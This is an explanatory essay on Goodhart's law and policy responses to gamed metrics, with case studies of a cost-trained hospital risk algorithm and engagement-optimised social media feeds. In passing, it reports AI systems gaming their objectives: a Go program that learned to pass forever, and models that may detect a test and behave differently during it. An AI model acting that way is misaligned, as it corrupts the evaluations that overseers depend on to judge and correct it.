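# Policy Responses to Goodhart's Law in AI: What Regulators and Evaluators Can Do About Gamed Metrics

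## How measures fail as targets, and what policy can change

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. The usual example is schools, where a government that wants educated pupils might judge teachers by test scores. Scores can then rise because pupils learn more, but also because teachers drill pupils for the test or someone alters the answer sheets.

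A system's goal is what people want from it, and often nobody can measure that directly. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal, and a metric is a proxy with a fixed rule for calculating it. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. Developers train an artificial intelligence system to raise a proxy score, and then customers, evaluators and governments judge the finished system by other proxy scores.

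Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries targeted quantities that had a stable relationship to inflation. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart concluded that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea, arguably before Goodhart. He held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it monitors.

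*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) distinguishes Campbell's concern, that participants exploit a measure, from Goodhart's, that a statistical relationship fails when the rules change. The second problem can occur without any cheating, so a policy that only looks for cheating will miss it.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four mechanisms, which often occur together. It uses "regulator" for anyone who selects or rewards cases by their score, including both a ministry and an engineer choosing between two versions of a program.

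Regressional failure comes from noise. An inexact proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest scores selects for large errors as well as large goal values. Height correlates with basketball skill, for example, but the tallest player in a league is unlikely to be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable.

Extremal failure happens when the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal does not hold. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design speed, so anyone who predicts damage from its readings will underestimate the damage in the worst storms. The cause may be a simple rule fitted to a narrow range of data, or the world may work differently outside that range, and more data from ordinary conditions helps little in either case.

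In causal failure, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between proxy and goal. A teacher who coaches a class in test technique raises its scores without teaching the subject, so the scores become a less reliable measure of who knows it. This can happen even if no pupil cheats and the teacher means well.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly legendary story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the authorities ended up with more snakes than before. In that story, the bounty created the motive. In other cases, the second party already wants something and works around a metric it knows the regulator will use.

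### What selection does to a noisy score

Noise in a metric can make high scores overstate the goal. Suppose every case has a goal value G, and an evaluator sees only a metric M = G + E, where E is an error independent of G. If G and E are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, half of the variation in M comes from the error, so the best guess at G is half of M. A case that scores 2 has an expected goal value of 1. With other variances, the expected goal value is M multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)).

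Under these conditions, stricter selection on M keeps raising the average goal value, although M overstates that value for the selected cases. The top 1 per cent of cases by M have an average score of about 3.8 and an average goal value of about 1.9. An evaluator who could see G and select the top 1 per cent directly would get an average goal value of about 2.7.

An error of the same size can instead be concentrated in a few cases. In this example, the metric is exactly right for 99 per cent of cases, and a fault adds 10 points to the other 1 per cent, chosen at random. The variance of the error is still almost exactly 1, and the overall correlation between metric and goal is still about 0.71. For ordinary cases this metric is better than the old one, since a score of 2 now goes with a goal value of about 2. But practically nobody reaches a score of 8 without the fault, so the top 1 per cent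 consists of the faulty cases. Their average goal value is 0, the same as random selection would give.

The fault is a crude stand-in for a heavy tail, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how badly a metric fails depends largely on the tail of the error. When the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. The result is different when the goal cannot exceed a fixed value and the errors follow a power law, a standard heavy-tailed family. As selection increases, the average goal value first rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been without selection. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does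 harm.

Selection can do harm, rather than merely stop helping, when errors follow a power law. Errors above a high level then exceed it, on average, by a fixed fraction of that level. If that fraction is one half and the pass mark is 10, a case with goal value 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and among such cases that pass, the expected error and score are both 15. A case with goal value 1 needs an error of only 9, so its expected error on passing is 13.5 and its expected score is 14.5, which is lower than the worse case's score.

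El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective an evaluator can safely be when errors are thick-tailed. If the metric and the goal correlate at 0.9, the evaluator should select at least about the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of teaching, health or safety can come close to that.

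However, these limits depend on how the goal's tail compares with the error's. When the goal is also heavy-tailed, the harm can begin much later, in one example only when selecting roughly one case in four million. When the goal's tail is sufficiently heavier than the error's, the metric becomes more reliable as selection becomes stricter. Whether a metric fails among the highest-scoring cases is therefore an empirical question for each metric, and it is hard to answer because nobody observes the goal directly.

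El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program has already shown. The metric underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, metric and goal correlated at 0.8. The setting with the best metric score, 61,099, had a goal value of only 986, while another setting had a goal value of 56,539. They do not offer this toy model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that the setting with the best metric score can do very badly on the goal even when the two are well correlated.

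The results so far mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Little changes when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. The correlation between score and goal among top scorers falls towards zero, but the goal keeps rising, a pattern they call benign. When the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, selecting for high scores drives the goal towards its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the tail is lighter. The effect of selection therefore depends on how the error relates to the goal, as well as on how heavy its tail is. Such a relationship is plausible in practice, because a firm with a poor product has the most to gain from gaming its score.

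Evaluators need to check the top scorers separately, because a metric can pass a check on a random sample even when it fails among them.

### Who does the gaming

A proxy in AI can be an optimisation target, which developers train or tune a system to increase, or a compliance metric, which a law or regulator uses to judge a firm or a system. Gaming has different sources in the two roles, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

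When a metric is an optimisation target, most of the gaming happens during training. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves the score, so gaming requires no intent. Thomas and Uminsky point out that in this kind of training the measure is the target by definition. They mention a reimplementation of the Go-playing program AlphaGo whose rules allowed passing and which learned to pass forever.

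The developer can also be at fault, by choosing a poor quantity to predict. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study in which researchers searched medical records for early signs of stroke and found that a benign breast lump or a colonoscopy seemed to predict stroke. The records contained billing codes for stroke, which patients have only if they see a doctor and get a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to identify who uses health care.

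An organisation regulated by a compliance metric has a motive to game it. Thomas and Uminsky draw on Bevan and Hood's study of English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency department, left patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen in under four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69 per cent said they were. With AI, the model being tested may also affect the results by picking up signs of a test and behaving differently during it.

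A measure can become a target, or be put to a use that nobody planned. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Once a developer uses benchmark scores to choose between training runs, the benchmark is an optimisation target, whatever its makers intended. Manheim describes a similar change in British schools, where officials took a phonics check that researchers had validated for finding children at risk of reading problems and used it to grade teachers and schools.

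### The remedies and their costs

Manheim and Thomas and Uminsky between them cover most of what a policymaker can try. Every option has a price.

- Better proxies sit closer to the goal, as when nutrition researchers test for micronutrients instead of asking people what they ate, but the data cost more and for some goals do not exist. Researchers tried this on a hospital risk score that predicted cost, and rules on what social media feeds optimise pursue a similar aim.
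- Diversification means using several proxies that fail in different ways instead of one, at the price of more complexity and a new set of loopholes with each addition. OpenAI added a signal of this kind when it brought thumbs-up ratings into ChatGPT's training.
- Secrecy keeps the details of a metric from those it judges, who then cannot aim at it, but secrets leak and hidden rules look unfair. Some AI leaderboards and coding benchmarks use hidden tests, whose items the evaluator keeps from developers.
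- Randomisation leaves to chance which measures count, or how much, and so makes gaming less profitable while also making rewards follow the goal less closely. Changing the conditions of a safety test is a related move.
- Choosing the metric afterwards, once everyone has acted, gives nobody a fixed target to game, but it delays feedback and leaves the evaluator room for favouritism.
- Human judgement can catch what a number leaves out, such as the mess a fast programmer leaves for colleagues, though it takes up people's time and invites flattery.
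- Minimum standards ask for a pass instead of the highest possible score, which relieves the pressure at the extremes, but firms may stop improving once they pass. Compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to the amount of computation behind a model, likewise replace a scale with a line.
- Audits, in which someone other than the builders examines a system or a firm's claims about it, can expose gaming that a reported number hides, but they cost money and depend on the auditor's independence. New York City's law on hiring software requires them, and AI companies face the question of who should choose and pay the auditor.
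- Using no metric removes the thing to game and may leave part of the system without management. California dropped one safety measure for self-driving cars, the disengagement report, in favour of others.

Which of these policies can work depends on why the measure fails. Secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric late can help when people or systems respond to the measure, but they do not correct a measure that becomes inaccurate in unusual conditions, such as a gauge that misreads in a storm. Minimum standards suit extremal failure because they remove the reason to push a metric beyond the range already observed.

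Diversification reduces noise. In the earlier calculation, averaging two proxies with independent normal errors of variance 1 halves the error variance, so an average score of 2 implies an expected goal value of 1.33 instead of 1. If the two proxies share the same error, the expected value stays at 1. Manheim gives the example of schools, where testing more subjects does not protect the results if pupils cheat on every test. Heavy tails also make diversification less effective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that a plain average is as heavy-tailed as its worst component, and recommend more robust ways of combining measures.

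Thomas and Uminsky would rather use several metrics without combining them into one score. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. They also recommend collecting qualitative accounts, because nobody can know in advance which numbers will capture what users experience. Their third proposal is to involve the people a system affects, starting when the metric is designed. This consultation takes time, and it may reveal that the parties want incompatible things. Manheim thinks that is worth finding out early, since no metric can serve a goal that contradicts itself.

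Setting a limit on a measure can also backfire. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews may work, airlines had to log those hours and tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could. Manheim suggests that crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours. A limit shifts the incentive from maximizing the measure to reaching the limit, so regulators have to set it at the right level.

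A metric becomes harder to keep secret the more it is used, because people infer it from who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on the scores have a reason to leak it. Manheim therefore favours secret metrics that evaluators use once and then replace, as examiners write new questions each year. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, an earlier version of the paper, Manheim (2020) concedes that even then, knowing the usual type of question is an unfair advantage. Choosing the metric afterwards risks favouritism, but the risk shrinks if the evaluator publishes the candidate measures beforehand and lets an uninvolved party set only the weights.

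Audits can fail because of their scope or timing. *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, a paper on hiring algorithms, argues that developers often limit an audit in advance to a narrow range of concerns. *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* points out that an audit comes after the design choices that may have caused the problem. An audit that reports a single number also becomes another compliance metric, with the same weaknesses as the others.

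Manheim adds two precautions that take little effort. Before adopting a metric, its designers can imagine how they would game it themselves. They can also set a date for reviewing it, since behaviour changes and a metric that works at first tends to fail later. Both seem sensible, but the evidence for all these remedies is thin. Manheim's table of trade-offs records his judgement of which remedy helps or hurts which quality, and Thomas and Uminsky document failures much more thoroughly than remedies. They do not report whether Clifford Chance's seven criteria reduced gaming.

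### Why people keep using metrics

Metrics can fail in many ways, but there is usually a good reason to use them. They often save staff time, since a small regulator can read a thousand reported numbers but cannot interview a thousand firms. A fixed rule also lets people compare one firm with another, or this year with last. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* adds that companies themselves want to show progress on AI governance and need a baseline to judge it against.

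Manheim distinguishes measurement for feedback from metrics that determine rewards. Employees have less reason to distort performance figures if their employer uses them to find mentors for struggling staff than if it uses them to set bonuses. Regulators are less able to use metrics only for feedback, since their findings usually carry consequences. Even a figure that a regulator collects only as an early warning can become a target if investors or newspapers start ranking firms by it.

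The remaining reason is the need to limit officials' discretion. An official who can judge each case freely can also favour a friend, and a firm that loses has no rule to appeal to. Manheim observes that managers who apply metrics selectively can use them to mask decisions they made on other grounds. Publishing a metric in advance restrains that kind of abuse but also gives every firm a target. Keeping the metric secret or choosing it late removes the target but returns discretion to the evaluator. That problem is probably more serious for a regulator than for a private firm, since the systems that public authorities choose face, in Manheim's words, "a higher burden for fairness and non-corruptibility".

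## Choosing what to predict: a hospital risk score trained on cost

In one well-documented case, a developer chose a poor quantity for a commercial algorithm to predict. US health systems used the algorithm to select patients for high-risk care management, a programme of extra help for people with complex illnesses. The goal was to find the patients who would have the greatest health needs. Medical records have no variable for future health needs, so the developer trained the algorithm on a proxy, the future cost of each patient's care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients.

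Many organisations relied on this algorithm or a similar one. In slides about the study, the US insurer SCAN Health Plan put this algorithm's reach at 70 million patients a year and the whole market's at 150 to 200 million.

### How an accurate prediction understated need

Spending is a reasonable first guess at need because sick people generate bills, but it also depends on whether they reach a doctor and what that doctor orders. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations and regulators, gives several reasons why US health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Black patients are more often underinsured or without reliable transport to a hospital, and there is evidence that doctors recommend less care for them.

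An algorithm trained on such records learns this difference in spending. It gives a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient, and the lower score is correct as a forecast of cost. A health system makes a mistake when it treats predicted cost as a measure of need and applies one cut-off to everybody.

Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 a year of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient, and that the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A White patient then qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five. This difference would remain even if the algorithm predicted every patient's cost exactly, so more data or a better model would not remove it.

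Leaving race out of the model does not help either. The algorithm used no race or income variables, but other information in the records was enough for it to accurately predict the difference in cost between Black and White patients.

This fault existed before anyone used the score, unlike a causal failure, in which selecting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Keeping the formula secret or changing it every year would have done nothing about the fault.

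### The gap in illness and the effect of a new label

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, comparing the algorithm's scores with each patient's later health. At the 97th percentile of the score, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Because a count of diagnoses might mislead, the researchers also looked at laboratory values and blood pressure. Black patients were again sicker on most of these measures at most levels of the score.

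The researchers then simulated a selection without the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This was an ideal selection, and no working algorithm in the study came close to it.

In a more practical test, the researchers changed only the label, the variable that a model learns to predict. They trained their own models for this, so the starting figure differs slightly from the commercial product's. When the label was total cost, 14 per cent of the high-priority group was Black. The share rose to 21 per cent when the label was avoidable cost, and to 27 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

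The developer also repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a label that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

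This is probably the best evidence that the remedy works, because it covers the commercial product and a much larger population than one hospital's. The test used past records, so although it shows that using a different label would have ranked patients more fairly, it could not show whether those patients would have become healthier.

### Auditing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook turns the study into a procedure that other organisations can follow. An organisation first lists every algorithm it uses, including simple scoring rules, and makes a senior executive responsible for keeping the list current. It then audits each algorithm in four steps.

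1. Name the goal. The auditor asks what decision the score informs and what an ideal score would tell the person making it.
2. Name the variable that the algorithm predicts. This can take some digging. In the playbook's example, the head of a hospital team explains that a "risk engine" predicts risk, and the auditor discovers from the vendor's promotional material that it predicts one-year medical spending.
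3. Measure the gap by group. The auditor sorts patients by score and, at each level, compares the groups on the best available measure of the goal. If one group is sicker at the same score, the algorithm is biased by the playbook's definition.
4. Retrain the algorithm on a label closer to the goal, and repeat the measurement. If that is impossible, the organisation can collect better data, and if nothing works it should suspend or withdraw the algorithm.

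An ordinary accuracy audit would have missed the fault because it compares predictions with the variable the developer chose. Here that variable was cost, and predicted cost agreed with actual cost for both Black and White patients. No automatic check of the data can reveal that cost was the wrong choice, so someone has to state what the algorithm should predict.

Accuracy audits do work when the label is right. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate blood oxygen from light passing through a patient's skin. They performed poorly in Black patients, probably because developers had calibrated them mostly on White patients. Doctors wanted to know patients' blood oxygen, so comparing the readings with true oxygen levels was enough to expose the problem.

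The playbook reports finding mismatched labels more often than failures like the oximeter's. It lists examples from the team's work with health organisations, and some of these examples involve no machine learning.

| Use | Goal | Variable used | Why the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Find conditions that need immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources a patient will probably use | Use of resources varies by race and insurance |
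| Clinic scheduling | Predict who will choose to miss an appointment | Any missed appointment in the past | Some patients miss appointments because they cannot get there |
| Preventive care | Predict who will develop a disease | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
| Knee X-rays | Measure the severity of arthritis | The severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved groups |

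The triage example led to a full audit at a large academic medical centre. Emergency departments across the US use the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. The auditors asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, and translated the answers into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the medical records. They found the index was much better at identifying critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

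This audit also had to weigh errors differently. A place in a care management programme is expensive and giving it to one patient takes it from another, whereas a quick first look in an emergency department uses few resources. The auditors were therefore more concerned about critical cases that the index missed than about healthy people it moved up the queue. So an auditor needs to know what decision a score informs, as well as what it predicts.

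### What US law asks for

US discrimination law has dealt with bad proxies before. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for guards. The job required strength, but the prison system measured size instead of testing strength, and the rule excluded many women.

The main provision for health care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the term includes tools without software, such as a triage flowchart, so a hospital cannot avoid the rule by replacing a model with a paper checklist.

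The rule also requires organisations, from 1 May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Race was not an input to the cost algorithm, so a hospital that searched only for tools that use race would not find it, although the general ban would still cover it. The playbook instead advises auditors to concentrate on the target, and adds that a model with the right target may predict it better if it can use race.

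The ban on racial discrimination has survived so far. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity, and in June 2026 HHS announced that it would continue to enforce the protections based on race, colour, national origin, age and disability. It is harder to tell how actively HHS will enforce them for algorithms. Before the compliance date, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the department's enforcement intentions as "less clear", citing new policy priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of compliance guidance from the web.

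The second set of rules, on transparency, is about to lose most of its content. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic health record software. Developers have a commercial reason to seek certification because doctors and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare payment programmes. Under a rule known as HTI-1, developers had until the end of 2024 to provide "source attributes" for decision support tools, a set of disclosures often called a model card. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists the required disclosures, which include the tool's output, its intended use, descriptions of its training and test data, and whether it used demographic data. Developers had to write the card in plain language and make it available to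 users.

Such a card could have helped with the second step of a label audit if the developer had described the output as predicted spending, but much less if the developer had called it "patient risk." A duty to disclose the output also does not require anyone to change it.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements in its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal (HTI-5). According to the law firm Reed Smith, the reasons were that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and that the White House has a policy of deregulating AI. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) also defended the cards, comparing them to nutrition labels.

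ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, but it went ahead with the cut to model cards. According to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule ends every source attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

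ONC based its reasoning partly on developers' reports of little engagement from most clinical users, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Those reports may well be accurate, but they are weak evidence against using the cards for auditing. A doctor in the middle of an appointment has little reason to look up what a score was trained on, whereas someone deciding whether to buy or audit the software does.

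Hospitals are still responsible under Section 1557 for discrimination through the tools they use, but they will have to get information about those tools through contracts instead of relying on certification. A large hospital group can probably negotiate for disclosure, but a small rural hospital has less leverage. The National Law Review notes that some developers may still have obligations under Food and Drug Administration rules and discrimination law.

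### Replacement labels are proxies too

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it can still make people with poor access to care look healthier than they are. A diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor, as it did in the stroke records described earlier. Laboratory values are more objective, but they also exist only for patients who come in. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this in the playbook and recommend checking a score against several measures of health, though people who never visit a clinic will still be missed if every measure comes from clinic visits.

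One of the playbook's partners tried to fill the gap with new data when it looked for patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual approach would have treated people without a blood sugar test as having normal results. The partner instead trained a model only on patients who had taken the test, used it to predict results for everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest predictions. Early results suggested that the model was finding disproportionately many patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. Collecting new data seems to address missing data more directly than choosing another label, but it costs more, and a model trained on tested patients may be less accurate for people who differ from them.

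Changing the label can also create a new reason for gaming. If a health system gets more places or money for patients with more recorded conditions, it has an incentive to record more conditions. Diagnosis codes already vary with billing practices, so some of the increase could happen without anyone inventing an illness.

The audit's measurements can also be gamed. A vendor could raise the Black share of a high-priority group by adding points to the scores of randomly chosen Black patients, which would do little to find the sickest people. Comparing illness between groups at equal scores is harder to game, but it does not show that a score is useful. If two groups are equally sick on average, randomly assigned scores would pass, because patients with the same score would be about equally sick in both groups. An auditor has to check how well the score predicts the goal overall, as well as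 the gap between groups.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2025) identify a key assumption in the case, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. Some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments, while some moderately ill patients could avoid a hospital stay. If the purpose is to improve health as much as possible, need is only a proxy for benefit. Estimating benefit requires comparing similar patients with and without the programme, which is more work than swapping one column of a dataset for another.

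### From one corrected product to a general rule

There is some evidence that organisations have taken up label audits. The playbook reports work with dozens of them and thanks several insurers by name, including Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina and Harvard Pilgrim. But this evidence is self-reported, comes from work with willing partners, and does not include how many algorithms the partners changed or how many kept the new label afterwards.

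Later research suggests that the practice had not become standard. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) stated that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed health models for bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) similarly found few substantial efforts to deal with bias in the data behind health algorithms, as opposed to adjusting the models.

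The researchers in the original case also had unusual advantages. They had the scores and the later health records of the same patients, the records already contained a better label, and the developer cooperated. A regulator auditing the whole market could not count on any of these. An article from Brookings argues that regulators could still audit the models without examining their inner workings, because the test needs only an algorithm's scores and a measure of the goal. Vendors could keep their trade secrets, and regulators would not have to understand every possible cause of bias.

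That is an advantage over rules about inputs, but the regulator would still need health outcomes by race, which many organisations do not have in usable form. Where records lack race, the playbook suggests estimating it from surnames and addresses, which works better for groups than for individuals. The regulator would also have to decide who states the goal. A vendor allowed to define it could say its product is meant to forecast spending, and would then pass. The hospital that uses the score to allocate care is better placed to say what the score is for, but its choice also needs scrutiny, ideally from an auditor independent of both the hospital and the vendor.

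## Regulating what social media feeds optimise

The developer of the hospital risk score cooperated when researchers showed that cost was the wrong thing to predict. Social media companies have more to lose from a similar change, because the proxy their feeds optimise also brings in advertising revenue. Each feed runs on a recommender system, software that selects and orders what a user sees. Most large platforms tune it to increase engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching.

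The goal is harder to state. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call it long-term user value in *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute. They mean what people want from a platform when they think ahead, rather than what they do on impulse.

### How a feed ranks posts

A typical feed works in four stages. The platform removes posts that break its rules, picks a manageable number of candidates from what may be billions of items, gives each candidate a score, and then adjusts the order, for example to avoid showing several similar posts in a row. Most of the policy argument is about the third stage. For each candidate, the software predicts how likely this user is to take various actions, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds up the results:

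score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

The predictions come from data, but people at the company choose the weights. On some platforms, a neural network produces the score directly, and engineers train it on values they assign to each kind of past action. This puts the weights in the training labels instead of the ranking formula, so a regulator who asks only for the formula will not find them.

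Engagement is a reasonable first guess at what people want. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. But filling in a survey or choosing a setting is better evidence of what people want, because it takes some thought, whereas they often click and scroll without any. Moehring and colleagues borrow an example from other researchers, in which a party guest who is trying to eat healthily empties a bowl of crisps and the host takes this as a request for more.

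Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the platform's rules, even when people later say they dislike the posts. He called this pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues disagree, because ranking by engagement gives people a reason to make such posts.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

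In January 2018, Facebook tried to replace its proxy with a better one. It announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations among friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and articles. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to value that time more.

In 2021, The Wall Street Journal described how this worked, using internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like counted for one point, a reaction (such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without comment for five, and a substantial comment for 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how close the people involved were. The table applies a simplified version, without that adjustment, to two invented posts.

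| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Chance of a long comment | Score, likes only | Score, new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| An inflammatory political claim | 5% | 3% | 4% | 0.05 | 1.40 |

The photograph, which wins easily when only likes count, loses easily under the new points. A furious comment counts for as much as a kind one, so the metric rewards arguments between strangers as well as the conversations between friends that Facebook intended it to reward. Adjusting for how close the people are helps a little, but the metric still rewards political arguments between relatives.

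According to the Journal, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and politicians were turning towards outrage to get more comments and reshares. One Polish party told the company that the change had shifted its posts from about half negative to 80 per cent negative. This is adversarial failure, and it did not require anyone to know the points, because a party's staff could see which of their posts spread and make more like them.

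This evidence is limited because the party had an interest in blaming Facebook for its own tone, and politics in many countries was becoming angrier for other reasons. Better evidence comes from a later correction. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had gradually cut the weight of the angry reaction, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity apparently did not fall. This suggests that giving weight to the angry reaction had done harm for little commercial benefit.

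Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* uses the 2018 change as a case study and compares Facebook's repairs to a game of whac-a-mole. Facebook could make them because it had the data and controlled the weights. Outsiders only learned about the weights from a leak three years after the change.

### What happens when researchers re-rank feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between engagement and what users say they want. They collected the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for a group of users and the most recent tweets from accounts those users followed, then asked the users about both sets. They registered their analysis plan in advance.

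The algorithm's selection contained more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose, but they did tend to prefer its selection of tweets overall. The results therefore do not support a blanket claim that engagement ranking gives people what they dislike.

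Milli and colleagues also tested a replacement, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and partisan content but may also have favoured tweets that users already agreed with. Stated preferences are therefore another proxy, and may leave out something the public cares about, such as exposure to opposing views.

Researchers have used browser extensions to test how a different feed affects people over time, which asking them about tweets cannot show. The extensions rearrange a feed on the user's computer without the platform's help. In a 2025 study in *Science* by Piccardi and colleagues, 1,256 volunteers used an extension on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension moved them down the feed for some volunteers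 and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people's feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had roughly the opposite effect. In The Conversation (2025), the researchers called the study a first step and said they planned to investigate long-term effects.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) was larger and covered Facebook, X and Reddit. Its organisers tested five ranking algorithms at once, assigning a seventh of the participants to each and the other two sevenths to a control group, and compared how attitudes changed in each group. Unlike earlier extensions, theirs could add posts as well as reorder them. They report that polarisation fell without a drop in engagement. If that result holds up, it weakens the claim that companies must choose between a healthier feed and a profitable one.

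However, only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024 kept it for at least a week, a loss of 45 per cent. The results therefore describe people willing to keep such software, and they could mislead if different algorithms drove away different kinds of people. The organisers also recruited only people who did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a desktop computer, while most people mainly use phones.

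In other experiments, around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. They tried chronological order, fewer reshared posts and more posts from the other political side, but none of these changes reduced polarisation. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that the Meta studies tested the wrong algorithms. Showing people more posts from the other side is different from showing them posts that appeal to both sides, a method known as bridging.

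They also expect larger effects if a platform adopted their algorithms, partly because creators would adapt their posts to the new ranking. That could happen, but the Facebook case is a reason for caution. An extension on a few thousand computers gives a political party no reason to change what it posts, so these experiments measure a new proxy before anyone has tried to game it. If a whole platform used a bridging score, people would look for easy ways to raise it, perhaps with bland posts or faked approval from the other side.

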